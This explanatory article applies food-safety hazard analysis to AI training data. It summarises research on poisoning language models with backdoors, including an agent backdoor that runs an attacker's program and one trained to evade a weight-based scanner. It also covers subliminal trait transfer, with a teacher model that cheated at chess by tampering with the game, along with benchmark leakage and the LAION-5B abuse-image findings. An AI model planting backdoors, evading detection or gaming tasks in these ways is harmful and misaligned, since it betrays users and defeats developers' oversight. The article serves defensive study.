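| 2 billion | 40 billion | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 1,548 |

The limit would probably protect the smallest model, but it would allow the largest one six times the dose that worked.

Adding clean documents to a training set doesn't change the number of poisoned ones the model trains on, and if the extra documents come from the open web, some of them may be poisoned too. Dilution helps in a dairy because each customer drinks only a glass from the tank, and adding clean milk leaves fewer bacteria in each glass, whereas a model trains on its whole dataset. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset whatever dilution does occur.

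The pattern held for a second backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. It also held for fine-tuning, where attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate, whether the fine-tuning set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

A developer could instead set the limit as a count, such as fewer than 100 documents with the same trigger. But the pretraining runs included no test between 100 and 250 documents, and 100 documents failed only for the gibberish backdoor under one training method. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, a setting that controls how much each example changes the model.

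Microbiologists base pasteurisation limits on the most heat-resistant organism they expect to find. A comparable limit for training data would be based on the harmful behaviour that takes the fewest documents to plant, but nobody has identified that behaviour. Other behaviours may take many more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that getting a model to produce gibberish with 250 documents doesn't show that the same number could teach a frontier model to steal data.

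### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer everything in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list came from a user called Michael. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists, requested under other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

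They attribute this to the contrast that the clean lists provide. If every example has both the number task and the name, nothing in the data links the German influence to the name in particular. Once the same task also appears without the name and without that influence, the name distinguishes the two groups. Clean examples had the strongest effect when they closely resembled the poisoned ones. In their main fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues included a matching clean example for each poisoned one, which may be why extra clean data made little difference there.

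This makes testing data lot by lot unreliable. A developer might check a supplier's delivery by training a small model on it and looking for odd behaviour. The 5,000 lists would pass that test but create a backdoor once mixed with other data. It would be safer to test the delivery together with clean material of the same kind, in several proportions. In training sets of 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were.

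The language-model experiments used small models and tested only fine-tuning, with hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples. It is unknown whether clean web text has the same effect in pretraining.

### A hazard that does have a percentage limit

A percentage makes more sense for poison that lowers a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the resulting models predicted clean text. Their measure was perplexity, a score that rises as predictions get worse. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

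Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the share of corrupted tokens, and C and a are numbers fitted to the measurements. A developer who knew both numbers could choose the largest acceptable loss of quality, Δ_max, and rearrange the formula to get a critical limit:

ε_max = (Δ_max / C)^(1/a)

Both numbers changed with model size and the length of training, so the developer would have to measure them again for a new model. The developer also can't get the exponent from the usual theory, because the measured exponents were not whole numbers. The theory predicts an exponent of 2 if small amounts of poison shift a fully trained model smoothly away from its best settings, which means that halving the poison rate should cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues show mathematically that fractional exponents could arise if much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, but they offer this only as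 a hypothesis for real language models.

This kind of limit would suit nonsense from crawler mazes, where the main worry is a gradual loss of quality, but not a backdoor, which can leave the model's predictions on clean text as good as before.

### What survives post-training

A backdoor planted in pretraining can survive post-training on clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models on poisoned web text and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When triggered, the backdoor made the agent run a program of the attacker's choice on the user's machine.

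Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), who ran the HALFLIFE study of how comments get into datasets, tested a milder attack in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, that needed no trigger. The table compares the two experiments when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

| Planted behaviour | Parameters | After pretraining | After clean post-training |
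|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the attacker's program at least once in 32 attempts | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 13.1% |
| | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 51.9% |
| | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.7% |
| Prefers the favoured company (increase over a clean model) | 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| | 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| | 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

The agent backdoor became more effective during post-training. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the format of agent conversations, which the models learned only at that stage. A test right after pretraining would have missed most of the danger. The company preference faded instead, and the effect remaining in the two larger models is small enough that it could be noise.

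The kind of behaviour probably explains part of the difference. A preference without a trigger can affect any answer, so training on ordinary conversations may change it. Clean training examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them offers little opportunity to correct the triggered response. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

The two measures also differ. Hu and colleagues counted a test as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, which gave a rate of 92.7%. With a single attempt, the rate was 50.9%. The higher figure is reasonable for a hazard plan because an attacker with many potential victims may need only one success. Graf and colleagues compared how likely the model was to produce each of two answers, which can reveal a shift too small to change what the model writes.

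The 92.7% figure is also for the more effective of two kinds of trigger, ordinary text that some users' own requests would contain. The other kind was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. With that trigger, a single attempt succeeded 1.8% of the time, and at least one of 32 attempts succeeded 10.5% of the time. If every request had carried the same 1.8% risk, the figure for 32 attempts would have been about 44%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of requests or training runs.

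The dose is unlikely to explain why one behaviour lasted and the other faded. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' models trained on about 100 million poisoned tokens, and Graf and colleagues' largest model on about 52 million. But both doses are more than 100 times Souly and colleagues' 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues' figures imply about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor.

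Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses with the rare trigger. At the lowest, 2,500 short documents, the backdoor worked in 1.4% of tests after post-training. As before, a test counted as a success if any of its 32 attempts worked. That dose was about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount of text that reliably planted gibberish. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a dose of that size gives this agent backdoor only a small chance of working. A limit that ruled the backdoor out would have to be lower still, and they tested no smaller dose.

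Souly and colleagues greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on 50 to 100 corrective examples, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor from an open model called Pythia. The examples taught the models to answer German questions in English, which directly countered the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what someone has planted can't choose examples that way.

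In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, disabled a backdoor from an earlier stage of post-training. The backdoor had worked more than 90% of the time. The same method lowered the success rate of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent only from 92.0% to 91.3%. Developers therefore shouldn't treat post-training as a kill step without testing it against the behaviour they want to remove.

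A developer could run such a test much as juice processors validate a treatment, by adding harmless marker documents to a dataset, training a model on it in full and measuring what remains. Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of poisoned documents worked across model sizes, which suggests that cheaper, smaller models could stand in for a large one. Relying on that is risky, however, because Hu and colleagues found the same poison far more effective at 4 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion. Repeated runs also varied widely, from 24% to 84% at 1.7 billion parameters, so a single test could badly mislead the developer.

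### Looking for 250 documents among 260 million

Even a well-validated limit would need monitoring, and that means counting the poisoned documents. Consider a dataset of 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, about as much text as Souly and colleagues' largest training set, with 250 poisoned documents in it. If a reviewer reads n documents at random, the chance of missing all 250 is about:

(1 − n / 260,000,000)^250

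To reduce the chance of missing every poisoned document to 5%, the reviewer must read about 3.1 million documents, or 1.2% of the dataset. At three minutes each, this would take nearly 80 years of full-time work. The sample would contain about three poisoned documents on average, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer would recognise each one. If the reviewer recognised only one in ten, the sample would have to be ten times as large.

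The reviewer would have to read the same share, 1.2%, of any large dataset with 250 poisoned documents. For ten trillion words of text, that is roughly 160 million documents of this length.

The same arithmetic applies to food testing, though contamination there is usually easier to detect. Suppose a company tests 60 separate samples from a lot, the number of leaf pieces in the salad test, and rejects the lot if any sample is positive. If 5% of the lot is contaminated, the company will catch it about 95% of the time. If the contamination is as rare as the poison in this example, the chance of catching it is about one in 17,000.

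Sampling is still useful for finding widespread faults. If visitors' comments remain in 1% of the documents, a reviewer who reads 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Dataset maintainers could easily do this for every release.

A program could read every document instead of a sample. If it flagged one in every 1,000 clean documents, it would produce 260,000 false alarms, too many for people to check. But the developer could delete every flagged document and lose only 0.1% of the dataset to false alarms, so they needn't be a serious obstacle.

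Poisoned documents that the filter misses are the bigger problem. Cutting 250 poisoned documents to 100 requires a log reduction of 0.4, but if an attacker has planted 25,000, reaching 100 requires a log reduction of 2.4. The developer doesn't know how many were planted, so they can't show that the number remaining is below the limit, even if they have measured the filter's log reduction well.

### Testing the finished model

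Nobody can count the poison in the data, and ordinary tests of the finished model do little to reveal its effects. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The finished agents never issued the attacker's command on a set of ordinary requests without the trigger. A malware scan won't help either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the backdoor is in what the model has learned and involves no malicious code in its files.

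Microsoft researchers have built a more specialised scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by whether they produce the unusual internal patterns and outputs associated with triggers. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour.

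According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The detection rate is good, but 13 clean models are too few to establish the false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

The Hacker News (2026) notes that the scanner doesn't work on proprietary models because of the access it needs. A company could scan its own model, but an outside auditor would need the company's cooperation.

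The memorised text may also be hard to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This result comes from a single model, whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Such a trigger is probably harder to recover than a fixed phrase.

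In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested several search methods on about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the tester knows which harmful behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. The most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and measured how often each produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings.

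However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the result shows whether a tester would recognise it, which is easier than finding it. A tester trying every ordered pair of tokens from the same list would face 576 million combinations. More sophisticated searches never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, phrases that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

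Even a first-place ranking can be meaningless, because in one of the models 97% of the random tokens also produced the harmful behaviour. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself, so a tester could reject it without finding the trigger. Other backdoors have no specific trigger phrase. One group of models wrote negatively about a named public figure whenever that person was the subject.

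A more recent method looks for the trigger in the model's weights, its learned numbers, without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a calculation that identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, GPT-2-medium and SmolLM2-360M. The calculation did not find the trigger in either of two backdoors that the attacker had trained specifically to evade it, and both backdoors still worked every time.

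That evasion requires control of the training process, so an attacker who only plants text on web pages can't use it. It is a serious concern for someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger, but a test that fails against such a model might still be useful to a developer checking for poisoned web text.

These scanners could serve as verification, much as the enzyme test does in a dairy. Finding a convincing trigger would be a good reason to hold back a model and search its training data for the phrase. A clean scan would be much weaker evidence than a passed enzyme test, because the scan may not cover the kind of trigger an attacker chose.

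### Larger models and a control after release

None of these pretraining experiments approaches the scale of the largest current models. Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, and Hu and colleagues up to 4 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable because attack success rose with each increase in model size, but their largest model was less than seven times the size of their smallest. Many developers also add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on planted behaviour is unknown. It is also unknown how many documents are needed to plant more complicated behaviour, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program an agent edits.

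Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check a deployed agent's actions than to guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent must issue a command before it can do this kind of damage. A separate program can block the command, confine it to an isolated part of the computer, or ask a person to approve it.

Under Codex's decision tree, the critical control point should be a later step if that step controls the hazard. For this backdoor, that could be the check before a command runs. The critical limit could be that no program from an unapproved address runs without a person's permission. A computer can monitor this limit without any information about the poison. The check would not stop a model from recommending a particular company or repeating a planted false claim, because neither requires running a command.

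## Leaked test questions and data written by other models

An arithmetic problem is useful training material unless someone later tests the model with it. A list of random numbers is also harmless unless the model that wrote it had a bad trait and the model trained on it is closely related. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with either item, even on close reading, because the harm depends on where the item came from or how it is used.

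Food producers have the same difficulty with allergens. Peanuts are safe for most people but can kill a few. Roasting doesn't reliably make them safe for people with the allergy, so there is no kill step. Factories keep peanuts away from other ingredients, clean shared equipment between products, and print the allergen on the label so that people at risk can avoid it. These controls all depend on knowing what went into each lot.

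### Matching test questions word by word

Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The questions leak into training data even without an attack, because people discuss them on forums and publish solutions. A model may then score well because it has memorized answers, and its developer will overestimate what it can do.

The usual control is overlap matching. A program cuts each test question into every possible run of, for example, 13 consecutive words, and deletes any training document that contains one of those runs. Here is an invented question:

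> A baker makes 14 trays of rolls on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many trays does the baker make in total?

The question has 24 words, and therefore 12 runs of 13 words. A forum post that quotes it in full contains all 12, so the program deletes the post. A textbook might word the problem differently:

> On Monday a baker produced 14 trays of rolls, and on Tuesday she doubled that. What was her two-day total?

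The longest run of words the two versions share is "14 trays of rolls". A filter that matches any four-word run would catch the textbook version, but it would also delete every page containing "and twice as many". A German translation would share only the number 14. A model trained on any of these versions has still practised the same problem.

Benchmark authors can also label their files with a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can then search their data for the code and drop every document that contains it. The code also helps detect a leak after training, because a model that can complete it from the first few characters has almost certainly trained on a labelled file. But someone who copies a single question into a forum post usually leaves out the code, so a search for it misses the copy.

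In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much contamination gets past these checks. They searched Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining text for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. One pair asks for a program that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of lists it still has to process, while the one in the training data calls itself on each inner list. The two programs share hardly any text, but anyone who has learned either one can solve the problem.

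The researchers then applied several developers' published matching methods to the pairs they had found. The two benchmarks are CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character matching (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-word matching (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full method | 5.8% | 0.1% |
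| Claude Opus 4.5's full method | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

Even the combined result for CodeForces is a log reduction of only 0.05. The comparison slightly understates how well matching works, because the Olmo team had already run its own checks and the search covered only what was left.

At least 76% of the CodeForces problems and all of the MBPP exercises had an equivalent in the training data. The MBPP figure needs some caution because a language model classified the candidate pairs. When the researchers compared its classifications with their own, it had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't equivalent. With 100 candidates per exercise, an error rate that high would produce a false match for nearly every exercise. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, so the result depends heavily on that second check. MBPP is also so basic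 that any Python course would cover much of it, so it is debatable whether these matches count as a leak.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on data in which 4 items per 10,000 were reworded questions from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Scores on other MuSR questions, which the models had not seen in any form, rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In related experiments, scores on similar benchmarks mostly didn't rise, so the models had apparently become better at one test without becoming better at reasoning. The researchers found no reworded MuSR questions in Olmo 3's real data, so the experiment shows what such a leak would do.

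Developers often correct for leaked test questions by finding them and reporting the score without them. If training on the leaked questions also raises scores on the remaining ones, the corrected score is still too high.

Exact copies of test questions also get into training data. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark that the Olmo team used to report its results. The team has since fixed the error. Overlap matching is good at finding exact copies, so presumably nobody had used it to check that dataset against ZebraLogic. In HACCP terms, this was a monitoring failure, and a better matching method wouldn't have prevented it.

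### A coding benchmark that OpenAI dropped

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers widely used to compare coding models. Each task comes from a real problem in one of 12 public Python projects, and the reference answer is the fix the project's programmers wrote. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

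OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. The hidden tests for another task required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes.

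Engineers also audited 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, mostly because the tests rejected correct solutions. Even if every other task was sound, about a sixth of the whole benchmark was flawed. These flaws increased the advantage a model could gain from the leak, since a model that had memorized the original fix could meet unstated requirements.

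The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can calculate how much of that score came from memorization.

Removing the answers from the training data would have meant losing code from widely used software, which a coding model should learn from. Keeping the test away from the data is easier. OpenAI recommends putting benchmarks behind passwords, filtering strictly for canary strings, and paying experts to write tasks privately. It suggested SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it found less contamination there and no model that could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

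Dates can also be used to keep test questions separate from training data. If a developer can show that it collected its last lot of data in June, a test written in July can't have leaked into it. The data could still contain an older problem with the same solution, so the model may have practiced that solution even though it couldn't have seen the test.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

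The number lists that carried a German-speaking backdoor in *Homeopathic Learning* are an example of subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. A teacher model with some trait writes data unrelated to that trait, and a student model trained on the data acquires the trait.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They gave each teacher model a standing instruction, such as to love owls and think about them all the time, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on those lists and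 asked it for its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained a control student on lists from a teacher that had no such instruction.

The effect can be very large, but it is inconsistent across traits and models. When the teacher was instructed to love Donald Trump, a student based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control student. However, Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers that favored those animals, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait.

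Better filtering of the lists is unlikely to help. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary prose can carry traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teachers wrote faithful paraphrases of other texts, and two of the five animal preferences passed strongly to students despite aggressive filtering. A developer who cleans web pages by having a language model rewrite them may therefore add one hazard while removing another.

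*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that lists of numbers can pass more worrying behaviour than a fondness for owls from a teacher model to its student. One teacher answered in French whenever a request included a female name. Its student did so for 23.5% of requests with female names and none with male names. Another teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

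In both of those experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the finished text. Someone who buys a file of text doesn't receive those probabilities. But a third experiment used only finished text, and a student's accuracy at counting letters still rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

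### Why a shared starting point matters

In the original study, the owl preference passed between models built from the same base model but not between different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. A short calculation shows why a common origin helps. Suppose the teacher began as a copy of the student, and a small change Δ to its internal numbers gave it the trait. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how strongly each internal number affects that output. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step changes the student's numbers by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive step size. The product of that step with Δ shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

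Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Their result covers one small training step and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will appear in the student's behaviour. If the models have unrelated starting points, the approximation JΔ doesn't hold and the argument fails.

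Traits can still pass between unrelated models, though usually much more weakly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students and counted how many favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of runs did, with a median shift of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were pretrained on data in a different order, 19% did, with a median shift of 0.8 points. A shared origin made little difference when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, so avoiding closely related models is a better precaution when buying text than when training on probabilities.

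Researchers also dispute how often the effect would occur in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instruction given to the student. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the instruction it had trained with, but in only 12.9% without it.

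In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison but adjusted the learning rate separately for each size of LoRA add-on. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, the student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest add-on and 3% of the time after whole-model training. Whole-model training could also pass on the trait, but it needed far more distinct lists. Tang and colleagues also observed the effect in whole-model training, so calling it an "artifact" seems too strong. LoRA is popular because it is cheap, so a buyer with a modest budget may well be using the riskier method.

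### Labelling data with the model that wrote it

A developer who tests the student for bad traits without checking where the data came from may miss some, because the developer has to know which traits to test for and the student may acquire a different trait from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), where the traits included 30 favourite colours, students often shifted towards a related trait, so a test for the teacher's exact preference could miss the change.

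Egan and colleagues search for an unknown trait by fine-tuning several copies of a base model, each on a different kind of data from the same teacher, and comparing how the copies' internal numbers change. Each copy learns different skills for its task, but a trait of the teacher should change all the copies in about the same way. The researchers find the most consistent direction of change and exaggerate it until the model mentions the trait in unrelated answers. This method recovered animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B without any hint of what they were.

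This method is the best counterexample to the view that records are the only usable control, although it has been tried only on animal preferences. The calculation always produces some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so a person has to interpret the result. It also requires several datasets that the developer knows came from the same teacher, so it still depends on records.

For now, the most practical control is probably a record of which model wrote the data. Like an allergen label, it lets a developer keep each lot away from the models most likely to be affected by it. A sensible critical limit would be that no model trains on data from a related model that has failed its safety tests, or from an unidentified model. If a fault is discovered in a teacher model a year later, the developer can look up every lot it wrote and every model trained on them.

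The record needs to include the model's exact version, any further training, and the instructions it had when it wrote the data. In the owl experiments, the biased teacher and the harmless one were the same model with different instructions, so the name "Qwen2.5-7B" alone would not have distinguished the two lots.

A laboratory can test a biscuit for peanut protein and catch a false allergen label. No comparable test shows which model wrote a list of numbers, so a developer has to rely on evidence about the record itself. The control is also of little use for pretraining text from the open web, where people post model-written pages without saying so.

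### Buying and downloading post-training data

Records are easier to demand for post-training data, where the developer usually chooses each dataset individually. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes attacks that hijack coding agents through the post-training supply chain. Poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can both let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. According to ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, developers often treat such datasets and models as black boxes.

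A downloaded checkpoint should count as an ingredient, just as a dataset does, because post-training may not remove a backdoor already in it. The developer also needs to know which base model the checkpoint came from to tell which teacher models are related to it.

The table below proposes four checks for a delivery of post-training data, in the same form as a food company's specification for an ingredient it buys. The developer would keep the delivery separate from other data until it had passed all four.

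| Check | Critical limit | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Compare file hashes with the supplier's list | Every file matches | Data that was bad before the supplier computed the hashes |
| Search for canary strings and 13-word overlaps | No matches with a named list of benchmarks | Reworded or translated questions |
| Check who or what wrote each item | A named person, or a model with its version and instructions | A false record |
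| Train a small model on the delivery mixed with clean data | No unexplained change in a fixed set of behaviour tests | A backdoor whose trigger the tests don't contain |

The third check may be hard to enforce even with an honest supplier. A contractor hired by the supplier to write answers may paste them from a chatbot to save time, without the supplier knowing that the lot is now model-written. A contract could require contractors to write in a program that records their drafts, but this would cost more and intrude on them.

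A free dataset often comes with no contract and nobody to question. A developer should at least download it once, record the hash and work from that copy. If the publisher has also released the prompts, the developer could discard the answers and generate new ones with a model it has already tested. This would take computing time, and somebody would still have to check the prompts, but the developer would know which model wrote the answers and under what instructions.

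## Illegal images in LAION-5B: tracing and recalling a dataset

A developer also needs records of where data came from to withdraw a lot that turns out to be faulty. The food industry's basic system for this is called "one step back, one step forward". Each company records who supplied an ingredient and who received the product. No company sees the whole route, but an investigator can follow it from one company's records to the next. A lot code on each record shows which day's spinach a shop received, not just which distributor sent it.

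### From a bag of spinach to a field

In early September 2006, health officials in Wisconsin noticed a cluster of *E. coli* O157 infections. Within a week there were 50 known cases in eight states, and many patients remembered eating bagged spinach. The outbreak eventually made 205 people ill and killed three. The official account is the California Food Emergency Response Team's *Investigation of an Escherichia coli O157:H7 Outbreak Associated with Dole Pre-Packaged Spinach* (2007).

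Investigators collected leftover bags from patients' homes and found the outbreak strain in 13. Customers had cut the codes off two of them. The other 11 all had codes beginning P227A, where P was the processing plant, 227 was the day of the year (August 15) and A was the shift.

Plant workers had recorded the number of each of the 243 pallets they sent to the processing lines in that shift. Investigators matched these numbers to a separate log of each pallet's field, grower and date, and traced the code to four fields. They found *E. coli* O157 near all four, but the outbreak strain near only one, in river water and in the faeces of cattle and wild pigs. They never established how it got onto the spinach. Even so, a California official told CIDRAP News (*FDA releases final report on spinach E coli outbreak*, 2007) that this was the first time investigators had found a clear link from a patient's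 contaminated product to a farm.

The plant's records alone couldn't have identified that field, because the plant tracked ingredients only by shift. The field supplied about 1,000 of the shift's 36,700 pounds of baby spinach, and any bag could have contained leaves from all four fields. The plant also used spinach from the same field in products with other codes until September 6, so recalling only P227A would have missed some of that spinach.

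The actual recall was far wider. On September 15, the processor recalled all its products containing spinach with best-before dates from August 17 to October 1. But the P227A bags had a best-before date of August 30. New illnesses had peaked at about that time, so most customers had presumably eaten the contaminated spinach before the recall began.

The plant had a HACCP plan, with chlorine in the wash water as a critical control point. Its August records showed no major departures from the limits. Tracing was useful because a company can meet its limits and still sell contaminated food.

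### A lot-code rule that nobody has to follow yet

Farms and restaurants didn't have to keep one-step records. Even where the records existed, investigators in pilot projects for Congress couldn't always trace back from several shops or restaurants to the common supplier. Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026) attributes this to gaps in communication and the lack of shared terms and record formats.

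Under Section 204 of the Food Safety Modernization Act, the FDA must require better records for high-risk foods. The FDA's 2022 rule covers leafy greens, soft cheeses, eggs and nut butters, among others. Whoever first packs a listed food must give it a lot code, and later companies must keep that code as they ship and receive the food. A company that transforms the food, for example by making a salad mix, assigns a new code and links it to the old ones.

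Companies must also record details such as dates, locations and suppliers at "critical tracking events". These are harvesting, cooling, initial packing, the first receipt of fish on land, shipping, receiving and transformation. If the FDA asks for the records during an outbreak, a company normally has 24 hours to send them in a sortable spreadsheet.

The original compliance date was January 20, 2026. In August 2025, FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* proposed moving it to July 20, 2028, to give companies more time, and Congress then barred the agency from spending its 2026 funds on enforcement before that date. *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* (Beach, 2026) reports that the FDA has since drafted guidance that would reduce some companies' duties. *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11* (Marler, 2026)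 argues that the weeks before December 11, 2026 will decide whether anyone ever has to follow the rule.

Under one of the rule's exceptions, companies that pool certain raw crops from different farms need only keep the old one-step records. This exception is particularly relevant to training data because developers pool data at almost every stage, and a trace is most likely to fail at those points.

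### Finding images that researchers may not look at

LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links and captions, was used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material.

Most American institutions, including Thiel's at Stanford, cannot legally view such material, even to check it. His team therefore began with entries that LAION's own classifier had rated as probably sexually explicit, and sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view the images, checked the matches. The team also compared cryptographic hashes in the dataset with a US child-protection centre's list, and used a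 classifier to look for abuse images that weren't on any list. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers viewed no abuse images.

Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Thiel's report calls this a significant undercount, because lists of known images are incomplete and many links had stopped working. Thiel told Hendrix in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that about 30% of the links his team checked were dead. His "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what they found.

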